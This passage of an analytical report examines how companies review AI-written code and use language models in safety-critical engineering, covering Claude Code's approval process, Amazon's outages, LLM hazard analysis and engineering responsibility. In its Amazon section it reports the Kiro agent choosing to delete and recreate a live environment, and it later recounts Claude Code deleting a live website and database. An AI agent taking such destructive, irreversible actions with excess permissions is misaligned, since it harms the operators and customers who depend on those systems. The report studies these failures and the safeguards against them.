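Revert and incident rates act as a limit. Wang and colleagues reason that if these rates rise, the team has only moved human effort from reviewing code to repairing it.

This limit is a sensible way to stop a team from saving review time regardless of the consequences. But fewer human comments may mean that Claude fixed the small faults first or that people stopped reading, and the limit can help distinguish the two only if careless reading leads to reverts or incidents fairly soon.

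Counting the author as the one human is a significant concession. GitHub bars the person who assigned Copilot a task from supplying the required approval, but on the Claude Code team that person may be the only human involved. They are likely to notice if Claude misunderstood the request, but could easily miss that the request itself was a mistake. For example, someone might ask Claude to delete old session records without knowing that the support staff rely on them. Claude's change could do exactly what was asked and pass every test, though a colleague from another part of the product might have objected.

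In return, the team makes authors responsible for their changes. Its rule is "You land it, you own it", and the author watches the change after release along with the on-call engineer. This partly answers the objection that no one is accountable for a model's output, since someone has a clear duty to deal with the consequences. But an author can be responsible for code without understanding it. Responsibility may encourage authors to learn the code, but it may also weaken as each author lands more changes.

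### More merges and fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If human review had been the main safeguard against bad changes, that share would probably have risen as the team merged more code with less review. The figures are therefore good evidence that the process did not cause obvious, widespread breakage.

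The figures for merges and revert rate don't show that the team had fewer failures to deal with. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts rose by 20%. Both figures are minimums, so the actual number could have risen or fallen. The number matters because repairs take up human time, which the team is trying to save.

A revert rate also depends on how people divide their work. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20 of them, or 2%. If it splits the same work into 2,000 smaller changes and the same 20 faults lead to 20 reverts, the rate falls to 1%, although the software is no better. Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic, but agents do make it easier to produce many small changes.

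Other faults never lead to a revert. The team can turn off a flag or "fix forward", which means repairing a fault with a further change, and agents have made such repairs easy. If engineers used to revert a faulty change and now ask Claude to fix it, the revert rate will fall even if faults are as common as ever. Claudenews also suggests that flags may contain some failures before they become obvious incidents. A slow memory leak may take months to cause trouble, and a security hole may stay unnoticed until someone uses it. When the team published its results on October 15, faults in September's changes had had only a few weeks to appear, compared with at least three and a half months for June's. Counting only reverts within, say, 14 days of each merge would make the months comparable, though it would still miss the slow faults.

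Even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to the new approval process, because there was no comparison group. The Claude Code team compared the same codebase at two times, whereas Meta compared different kinds of changes. The team's models, tests and mix of work may all have changed in between, and claudenews raises the possibility that the team became better at choosing low-risk work for agents. The introduction of Code Review is unlikely to explain an improvement, since Anthropic was already using it on nearly every change in March. Sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers, a test Meta also did not run, would help isolate the effect of the approval process.

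Anthropic also has a product to sell, and it repeats the June to September figures in the paragraph of its Claude Ship announcement that promotes Code Review. It does add that Claude's review is one layer of a broader process. A customer who buys Code Review but doesn't have staged releases and quick rollback shouldn't expect the same result.

### Understanding code that few people read

Wang and colleagues say code review serves to find faults before release and to build a shared understanding of the code. Reverts and incidents are weak evidence of whether it achieves the second. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, June 2026) describes how teams used to gain this understanding almost by accident. Code took longer to write than to read, so senior engineers could keep up with their colleagues' work, and everyone learned how the system fitted together by reading one another's changes. Agents now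 write code faster than people can read it.

Knowledge of a code change can bypass people, as in an example that Cat Wu of the Claude Code team gave O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Wu had not got round to an issue, so a colleague's Claude fixed it. She learned of the fix only when her own Claude detected that the colleague's Claude had already merged it.

Nobody on the team has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and the team doesn't think anybody needs one. When someone needs to know about the code, they have Claude explain it. Few engineers ever understood the whole of a large system anyway, and a good explanation when it's needed may be more useful than a memory of a change from last year.

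An explanation on request helps only those who know what to ask. An engineer who changes how login sessions expire won't ask about billing unless they suspect a connection. Someone who had read a colleague's billing change a month earlier might remember, without having to ask, that it relied on those sessions. Claude could provide the same benefit only by mentioning the connection unprompted.

claudenews makes a second objection: if Claude both writes and explains the code, people need a way to tell when it is confidently wrong. An engineer who knows the code can often spot a bad explanation, but that is the knowledge this arrangement allows to fade. They can still run the program and compare what it does with what Claude said. That works well for a function with a clear result and poorly for a question such as why the team built a feature in a particular way.

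In Anthropic's training material for customers, teams also keep a written specification and plan alongside the code, and Claude checks each change against them. In one example, a page on an insurer's website requests data every time the screen refreshes. Claude objects because the plan requires the page to store the data, as the insurer's older system can handle only 50 requests a second. A reviewer who looked only at the code would probably not know about the limit. When a review flags the same mistake twice, the correction goes into a file of instructions that Claude reads before later reviews.

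When experienced engineers leave, such files preserve some of what they knew. But the files are written for a model to follow, so a team can build up good instructions while its members understand less of the system. A team could check for this by giving engineers a fault in code they own and seeing how far they get in diagnosing it without Claude.

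## Amazon: outages and a disputed sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly asked for more human review after outages. Meta and Anthropic published their own accounts of cutting back human review, but most of what is known about Amazon comes from leaked documents and the company's rebuttals. The documents and rebuttals differ on how much AI contributed to the outages and on whether Amazon required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

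### A deleted environment in December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer failed for 13 hours in mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use the tool to track their spending. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which it ran. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a senior AWS employee also told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

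In a statement on February 20, 2026, Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed user error. Someone had misconfigured a role, a set of permissions that determines what a user or tool may do. Amazon said that the same error could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

The role's excess permissions made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out, so both explanations can be true. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might have hesitated to delete a live system to fix a problem in it. Amazon's statement gives no figures comparing how often agents and people do damage with permissions they shouldn't have, which it would need to show that the agent made no difference.

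Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

Amazon has since trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* finds these measures hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but the two seem compatible, because many safeguards exist to limit the damage from users' errors. Still, the new rule suggests that one person with an agent had too much freedom.

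The newspaper's sources also described a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

### Two accounts of the March outages

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details, and the tracking site Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed the outage to a software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a week.

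Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting on March 10 that was normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for the meeting. The next day, Amazon published a rebuttal, and it also answered questions from Fortune. The two accounts differ as follows:

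| | Financial Times, citing the note and its earlier reporting | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in question | A "trend of incidents" over recent months | Separate outages within one week |
| AI's part in them | AI-assisted changes were one of several factors | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need it for AI-assisted changes | They do not need it |
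| AWS | At least two earlier AWS incidents involved AI coding tools | The March incidents did not involve AWS |

The first two rows can both be true. AI could have played a part in several incidents over a few months and in only one during a particular week. An engineer can also make an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Amazon says the engineer used no such code but followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

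Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, according to press reports that Roytburg cites. They may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment. The original wording is still evidence that somebody preparing the meeting thought AI was a factor, but the note did not specify which incidents the group would discuss. Amazon's account is more specific, though the company sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame.

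The disagreement over sign-off is harder to resolve. In a written statement, Amazon denies that it introduced "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools", which does not rule out an older rule. According to Rogelberg, Amazon went further in its answer to Fortune and said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The note may have contained a proposal that Amazon dropped or narrowed. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims, but does not list them. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both presented the additional review as established fact.

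Amazon appears to have tightened review in another way. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 Tier-1 systems, which directly affect retail customers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. As reported, the requirement depends on the system being changed, not on whether the engineer used AI. It would therefore be consistent with Amazon's denial, and it fits Treadwell's reported plan to add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the retail site. The report dates from the start of the reset, so it can't show whether outages became rarer.

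### What a second reviewer could have stopped

The incidents involved at least three kinds of failure: bad advice that a person followed, an agent with too many permissions, and a faulty deployment.

Following the recommendation from the wiki was an error of commission. A colleague who knew that the wiki was out of date could have prevented the mistake, but one who checked the advice against the wiki might have confirmed the advice. A reviewer's seniority would have helped only if the reviewer also knew that particular system. The reviewer would also have needed to see the step before the engineer took it. Amazon does not say whether the engineer edited code, changed a setting or ran a command, and ordinary code review might not have covered the last two.

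In the December case, a second person who saw the proposed deletion would have had a good chance of stopping it, because deleting a live environment is drastic and unusual. But they might still have approved it, as testers in the Claude Code experiment did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. With peer review for production access, the reviewer might not have seen the deletion, because a colleague can approve an engineer's access at the start of a session and the agent can delete something an hour later. The disputed sign-off rule would not have applied if the engineer was senior.

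Another reviewer may have been least useful for the six-hour outage. Amazon already had ordinary code review, as The Decoder notes, so someone had probably approved the code before it was deployed. Another reviewer would have helped only by noticing what the first had missed, which is hard when the fault depends on the live system. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit describes an example from his company. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but it rested on wrong assumptions about the underlying system and would have brought down the database.

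These judgements are tentative because Amazon has published little about the faults. It has not said which of the March incidents involved the wiki. Roytburg's headline links the bad advice to the site's crash, but Amazon did not attribute the six-hour outage to that advice in its statement.

### Would senior sign-off be a good rule?

Whether or not Amazon adopted the rule, there is a reasonable case for other companies to consider it. Senior engineers are more likely to know how a system behaves and where its documentation is wrong, which should help them judge when to overrule an AI. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that they stopped reviewing code altogether. Mandatory sign-off would at least record a second person's approval of each change.

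The main drawback of requiring sign-off is the time it takes senior engineers. Suppose one of them approves the work of four colleagues who each make ten changes a week, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing then takes more than 13 hours, a third of a 40-hour week. If agents double the number of changes, it takes nearly 27 hours. The senior engineer must then let changes wait or read them faster, and reading faster can lead to approval fatigue.

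Some of this review time would replace repair work that senior engineers already do. An engineer at a London software company told Nolan that letting less skilled staff build things with AI saved little, because a senior engineer had to fix the results when they broke. In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Reviewing changes earlier could prevent some of these repairs. But the survey found that senior developers shipped more AI-generated code than junior ones, and a rule that exempts senior developers would leave their code without the extra check.

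Amazon may also have had fewer reviewers. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. The concern is fair, but the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, according to Roytburg, and it is unclear how many experienced engineers left. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

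Another difficulty is deciding which changes count as AI-assisted. If the term covers only code that a model wrote, the rule would have missed the wiki incident, which Amazon says involved no AI-written code. If it also covers advice, the rule applies even when an engineer asks a model one question and then writes everything by hand. Under that broader definition, once most engineers use models every day, nearly every change by a junior or mid-level engineer would need senior approval.

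The narrower definition is also hard to enforce. A reviewer often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a line, so the company would have to rely on engineers to declare their use of AI. Those who did would wait longer to merge, which would give engineers a reason to hide it. Orosz (2026) says in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that Amazon was meanwhile encouraging engineers to use agents for as much work as possible, and thinks such incentives lead to overuse.

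Amazon later changed some of its guidance. In October 2026, it told engineers that not every task needs AI, according to *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role* (Kobie, 2026). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's revised role guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. This should reduce the pressure to use AI for its own sake, but Amazon can still work quickly. Bishop also reports that an AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

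A rule based on the affected system avoids having to define AI-assisted work. An engineer can look up whether a service is on a list of 335, and the extra review goes where a failure would be expensive. This is a coarse version of the risk-based routing at Meta and Anthropic. It requires two reviews even for a harmless change to a critical system, and it can miss a change elsewhere that brings a critical system down. Wharton recommends a compromise, in which senior engineers review AI-assisted or AI-suggested changes only if they affect areas such as revenue, legal compliance or customer experience. That reduces the reviewers' load, but the company still has to decide what counts as AI-suggested.

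### Limiting the damage without another reviewer

In its explanation of the wiki incident, Amazon says that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". Quinn similarly argues that there weren't enough safeguards to stop one person's mistake from spreading. Both descriptions suggest a need for controls that work even when everyone has missed the error.

The most direct way to control an agent like Kiro is to narrow its permissions. It could be allowed to read logs and edit settings but not to delete a live environment, even if its plan called for that. Orosz suspects that an engineer gave Kiro overly broad permissions, and holds the engineer responsible for not setting limits. He also acknowledges that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect, which is a good reason to set the limits centrally. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can waive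 that requirement, and an engineer in a hurry is likely to do so.

The problem also occurs with other companies' tools. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer using Claude Code, lost a live website and its database because a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat them as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and later blamed the loss on letting the agent handle the changes from start to finish. Narrow permissions, however, also stop an agent from doing some legitimate work, and someone has to keep them up to date.

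Bad advice needs a different remedy, and Wharton suggests making agents cite up-to-date sources. If the AI tool had shown the engineer which wiki page it had used and when the page was last edited, the engineer could have judged the advice without a second person. An old edit date is a reason to doubt the page, although a recent one doesn't prove that the page is correct.

Staged release is better suited to faulty deployments. Comparing completed orders on the canaries with those on other machines should quickly expose a fault that stops customers from checking out, and trigger an automatic rollback. The comparison works less well for faults that appear only under full load or that affect a shared database.

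Staged release would not have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, because the agent was acting directly on a live system rather than releasing a new version. Automatic rollback also has limits after a deletion. Engineers can rebuild servers from a stored description, but they can recover lost data only if a copy exists that the agent had no permission to delete.

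## Safety-critical and licensed engineering: where a person must answer for the result

Amazon's outages cost the company sales and inconvenienced its customers. A fault in a car's brakes or an aircraft's flight controls can kill people, and rolling back the software cannot undo that. Engineers must therefore show that such systems are safe enough before they go into use. Someone must also answer for that claim, usually a licensed engineer or a company that needs a regulator's approval.

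Testing can't show that a system is safe enough when the acceptable failure rate is so low. A common target for the most serious failures of an aircraft system is fewer than one per billion flight hours. If testers see no failure in *n* hours, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the system met the target, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying non-stop. A staged release has the same weakness, since a fault that rare is unlikely to appear on the first few aircraft.

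### Hazard analysis and the safety case

Engineers fill the gap by reasoning about what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the usual steps for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers first describe what the system must do and the environment it will work in. In hazard analysis, they look for circumstances in which the system could cause harm, such as the aircraft pitching down without a command. They then write safety requirements that remove or reduce each hazard, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. New hazards can appear along the way. If engineers add fire suppression to an electronics bay, they must also consider what happens when the suppression fails.

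The engineers set all this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The top claim might be that a water heater will not scald anyone. A claim about each hazard would support it, and calculations and test reports would support those claims. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

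Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements that did not deal with the hazards. Before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not properly dealt with the possibility that one faulty sensor would lead software to push the nose down. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, which checks whether the finished system meets its requirements. The industry verifies mainly by code review, testing and automated code analysis.

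Most of the review at Meta and Anthropic is verification, which means checking whether the code does what it should. If aviation is a guide, a model could cause more harm by overlooking a hazard when engineers are deciding what the system should do than by writing a faulty line of code.

### A model lists the dangers of a water heater

Take an electric water heater with a tank, a heating element and a temperature sensor near the bottom. A controller switches the element on when the sensor reads below 60°C. An engineer asks a model what could cause scalding water to reach the tap. In this invented example, the model gives five causes:

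1. The sensor reads too low, so the controller keeps heating.
2. The switch that powers the element sticks in the "on" position.
3. A software error raises the target temperature.
4. The user sets the target temperature too high.
5. The gas burner fails to shut off.

The engineer can reject the fifth in seconds, because the heater has no gas burner. The other four are reasonable, and the engineer can check each against the drawings and choose a remedy, such as a separate cut-out that disconnects the element if the water near the sensor gets too hot.

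The list omits a cause in which nothing breaks. If somebody runs the tap briefly many times, each burst lets cold water in at the bottom, beside the sensor, and the controller switches the element on. Hot water collects at the top and can become much hotter than 60°C. The cut-out doesn't help, because it is at the bottom too. Some methods of hazard analysis are meant specifically to find harm that arises while every component works as designed, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes as among the most influential.

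The list also omits the risk of Legionnaires' disease, which the engineer didn't ask about. The bacteria that cause it grow in lukewarm water, so lowering the target temperature, an obvious way to prevent scalding, could increase that risk.

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tried a similar exercise with ChatGPT on three increasingly complex versions of a simple water heater. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that 64% of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information. That percentage covers only what ChatGPT wrote, so it doesn't measure how many causes ChatGPT missed.

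### Why missing items are harder to catch

An engineer who accepts the gas burner makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks the repeated short bursts makes an error of omission. A wrong item is specific enough for the engineer to check against a drawing. To find a missing item, the engineer has to redo the analysis, with no clear sign of when the search is complete.

The catch rate *c* in the earlier cost rule is therefore two rates, one for wrong items and one for missing items, and a reviewer who catches nearly every wrong item may catch few missing ones. The losses also differ, because a wrong item that survives review usually wastes money on an unnecessary safeguard, while a missing item leaves the danger in the product.

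Siddique argues that reading a model's list first also makes the engineer's own search worse, in four ways:

- The list suggests which kinds of hazard count. After reading about a faulty sensor and a stuck switch, the engineer thinks of more parts that could break.
- Checking the listed items takes most of the engineer's time, because it is a bounded task with visible progress.
- An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the model didn't mention may doubt it and drop it.
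- Managers who see a model draft an analysis in minutes allow less time for the whole job.

The first two fit what Tufano and colleagues found in code review, where developers who started from GPT-4's comments found hardly any of the defects the model had missed.

### Who should go first?

If Siddique is right, the engineer should do the analysis before consulting the model. For the water heater, the engineer would write a list from the drawings, then give the model both and ask what is missing. The engineer can then accept or reject the model's additions, which is the easier job. The model's omissions matter less because the engineer no longer starts from its list.

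Siddique compares four arrangements, assuming that an engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and a model alone finds 65%:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| Model first, then the engineer reviews its list | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, model only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| Three engineers and a model work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
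| Engineer first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

None of Siddique's figures is a measurement. For the model-first arrangement, Siddique assumes that the engineer keeps 80% of their ability after reading how the model frames the problem, spends 30% of the effort on independent search, retains 70% of the findings that the model didn't make, and has 60% of the usual time. Multiplied together, these factors leave the engineer with about a tenth of their normal ability. The model finds 65% of all hazards and the engineer finds about another 3%, for a total of 68%.

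The 90% figure for engineer-first work is based on the engineer having as much time as before. If managers cut that time by 40%, as Siddique assumes they do when the model goes first, the same formula gives 67%. The advantage disappears, so protecting the engineer's time matters at least as much as choosing who goes first.

The best order also depends on who is doing the work. For a novice who would find only 40% of the hazards alone, the formulas give 66% with the model first and 59% with the novice first. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) slightly supports this. In this pilot study, 41 people judged whether security threats were realistic, and most of those who received a model's advice knew little about security. The results suggest that the advice may help novices miss fewer real threats, but not reject false ones.

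Better models would weaken the case for having the engineer work before the model. By Siddique's formula, the model-first arrangement matches the engineer alone once the model finds about 84% of hazards by itself. (Siddique gives 74%, which seems to be a mistake.) The figure for separate work is weak evidence of the value of models, because it comes almost entirely from having three engineers. Removing the model from that formula lowers the result by less than 0.2 percentage points.

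Siddique calls for experiments that compare the arrangements directly. Some practitioners already prefer to think through a problem before consulting the model. One participant in *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for finding privacy risks, listed their own ideas before reading the model's to avoid bias.

### How well do models analyse hazards?

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on hazard analysis for cars. They gathered 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in industrial projects, and used 1,000 of them for the test. In every case the car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other road users vary.

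Each model had to describe the hazardous event and identify who was at risk. It then rated how often the situation arises, how badly someone could be hurt, and how easily people could avoid the harm. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, converts these ratings into a level that determines how strict later safety work must be. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the levels above it run from A to D, with D the strictest.

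The models nearly always identified the right people but did much worse at describing the event. The best average score for matching the experts' chain of cause and effect was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model did the scoring, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. *SAFARI* still presents describing hazards as a strength of the models, which is hard to reconcile with that score.

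The models often left out important circumstances. In one case, the experts described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and omitted the distance. The slope and the distance both affect whether the driver could stop in time. However, the published scenario mentions only the distance, so the model may not have known about the slope.

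The best combination of model and prompt gave the right final level in 53% of cases. When two engineers checked the reference answers, they agreed about 90% of the time, though reviewing an existing answer is easier than producing one. Wu, Wang and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist. The rules scored higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

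The most worrying error is rating a dangerous case as QM, because engineers may then do no further safety work on it. The models made this error on 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C when the prompt contained three worked examples, and on 41.0% when it also asked them to reason step by step before answering. A reviewer can see a wrong rating and correct it, but if nobody does, everyone who relies on the analysis will leave the hazard out of their later work.

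The test supplied the malfunction, so it can't measure how often a model would overlook one. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports a more open-ended test. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a chemical plant section by section, asking what would happen if, say, the flow were too high or stopped. Four models did the whole study without help, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. As safeguards, they proposed mostly procedures, such as telling an operator to watch a gauge, and few physical protections, such as a valve that closes itself.

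Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but neither test measures the share of real hazards that a model's list leaves out, which is what an engineer most needs to know. Nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare the model's list with, and accident records are a poor substitute. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses voluntary incident reports to generate and evaluate scenarios, and warns that such reports favour events that people noticed and survived. It recommends using the scenarios to supplement standard methods of finding hazards.

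### Where in the lifecycle models can help

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) consider uses of models throughout the lifecycle of a safety-critical system. They argue that models can help substantially as support tools but are a significant source of risk without suitable safeguards. To choose the safeguards, they classify each use by its potential impact, the model's autonomy, and how observable the result is.

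The water heater example shows why risk tiers should account for observability as well as predicted harm and the agent's freedom to act. If a model turns an engineer's finished safety requirements into test scripts, a person can compare the scripts with the requirements. A model that writes the list of hazards may have no more autonomy, but its most serious mistakes are the hazards it omits, which a reviewer can't see by reading the list.

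Thomas and Wagner compare the safeguards with those that engineers use for conventional automated tools. The comparison is useful but limited, because a language model may give a different answer when it receives the same input again. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, should give the same output each time, so engineers can test it and then rely on it. Siddique also objects that approving only the tool ignores its effect on the person using it, and wants assessors to approve the whole workflow, including who does the analysis first.

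Thomas and Wagner warn against both relying too much on models and rejecting them without good reason. Caution can also lead to deaths if an engineer refuses to consult a model that would have identified a hazard the engineer missed.

### NASA's reasons for caution

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found no convincing evidence that models could write or criticise safety cases. They identified 14 works on the subject, only 8 of which described a test of whether the idea worked.

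Some of the tests asked questions about the notation for safety arguments that a model could answer from online manuals. Others asked models to reproduce work that people had done. In one, a model looked for reasons to doubt 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the reasons people had listed. Graydon and Lehman object that models may have been trained on such published examples, and that small academic examples leave out much of what a real safety case needs.

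Graydon and Lehman also doubt that human supervision makes up for a model's weaknesses. Supervising an argument is a different task from writing one, and we don't know how well people supervise. Most of the cost of a safety case comes from gathering evidence and thinking, so a model that only writes the text saves little. Engineers given a finished draft may also be tempted to skip the thinking. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common objections, as well as with unaided engineers.

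A report quoted in digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can't be trusted* uses a submersible Lotus to illustrate the danger of unusual cases. Standard reasoning about keeping water out of a car doesn't apply to one that travels underwater. According to the report, a person would notice this, but a model trained on ordinary cars might not. The report also identifies a problem with trying models on less critical systems first. Engineers monitor those systems less closely, so they would learn less about whether the models were working.

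The objection about supervision doesn't depend on models being bad at reasoning. A better draft contains fewer errors, but it also gives the reviewer fewer reasons to look for what is missing. The report's description of models as machines that don't think and can't reason from principles fits current models much less well than those of early 2025, and a current model would very probably identify the Lotus as unusual.

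### The case for wider use

People also produce bad safety cases. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) expects the burden of proof to shift. Engineers must now justify using AI, but may one day have to justify not using it. An early study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), found that people working closely with ChatGPT may produce better hazard analysis than experts working alone.

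A modest way to use models more widely is to limit them to summarising evidence from other tools. Kirilenko (2025), who works for the testing-tool vendor Parasoft, recommends this in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* and wants every statement linked to evidence that a person can check. In one example, a model condenses a 50,000-line report on possible faults in code into ten patterns in 45 seconds. A reviewer could catch an invented fault by following the links, but would have to read a sample of the original report to find a pattern that the summary left out. Kirilenko still wants a qualified person to build and sign the safety argument.

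Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, go further and propose that models make some decisions in pharmaceutical manufacturing. GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the rules that drug makers must follow. Suitable tasks include reviewing batch records and handling complaints. The seven layers are:

1. Input checks reject invalid data, such as a batch number that doesn't exist, and requests outside the system's intended use.
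2. The system retrieves relevant specifications and procedures and supplies them to the model.
3. The manufacturer chooses a model whose abilities and limits it has documented.
4. Further training on examples with expert-approved answers makes the model's output more consistent.
5. Output checks confirm critical details, such as drug names, and hold back answers with low confidence.
6. Monitoring sends doubtful cases to people and tracks whether the model's performance changes.
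7. Explanations and an audit trail record how the system reached each decision.

Not every use needs all seven layers. Bechmann and Albrechtsen sensibly require that the system miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces. As part of the sixth layer, they suggest giving a sample of cases to both the system and a human assessor and comparing the answers. This is a good way to detect omissions if the assessor doesn't see the model's answer, for the same reason it helps to have the engineer analyse first.

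The comparison suits a task such as assigning a complaint to a category, where a case usually has a right answer. It would work less well for hazard analysis, because two competent engineers can produce different lists of hazards and both miss the same one. Bechmann and Albrechtsen report no trial of the framework and leave out its cost. They acknowledge that a second model used as a checker can share the first one's weaknesses. Some regulators favour rules that depend on the risk of each use, while others are considering a ban on language models in GMP decisions.

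### Responsible charge

In the United States, state law requires a licensed engineer to take responsibility for many kinds of engineering work, such as plans for public water systems, whereas a software company can largely decide for itself who approves a change. The engineer marks the documents with a personal seal and has a duty, called responsible charge, to direct the work and answer for it.

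The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied this duty to AI in a hypothetical case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to check A's drafts but has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at a site that A has monitored for over a year. A uses AI to write the first draft of both.

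A checks the report thoroughly against journal articles and searches for copied phrases. A only skims the plans, although A has not used the drafting tool before. The client is satisfied with the report apart from minor edits, but notices that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

NSPE's ethics board reached three conclusions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. A was competent and checked the text properly, but put the client's confidential information into an open AI tool without permission and didn't cite the necessary technical sources.
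- Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the documents.
- A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. The board still recommends considering disclosure when AI plays a significant part, and its discussion goes further than its ruling by saying that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure.

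A more careful review might have caught both faults in the plans. But under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, the engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion", and reviewing documents after somebody else has prepared them is not enough. The missing safety features suggest a practical reason for this. Unless engineers first write down what the regulations require, they have nothing to compare the plans with and see only what the tool included.

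The board likens the AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the AI's output, and accept it only after understanding it. The AI may then do much of the drafting, provided the engineer makes or directs the engineering decisions.

The board is less clear about the report. A also reviewed this after the AI had drafted it, yet the board found that the report remained under A's direction and control, possibly because A had supplied the information, refined the prompts and checked the result in detail. The board doesn't say how much involvement a longer or more technical document would need.

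Opinions from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) are ethical guidance, while state boards license engineers and enforce the law. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool and says its laws and rules do not directly ban it.

Responsible charge requires more than the Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it", which an author can satisfy without having made any of the design decisions. A licensed engineer has to direct the work as well as answer for the result. If agents produced thousands of design changes a day, one engineer could hardly direct each one. The engineer might still set the requirements and limits for the whole system, but it isn't clear from NSPE's opinion whether that would be enough.

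### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

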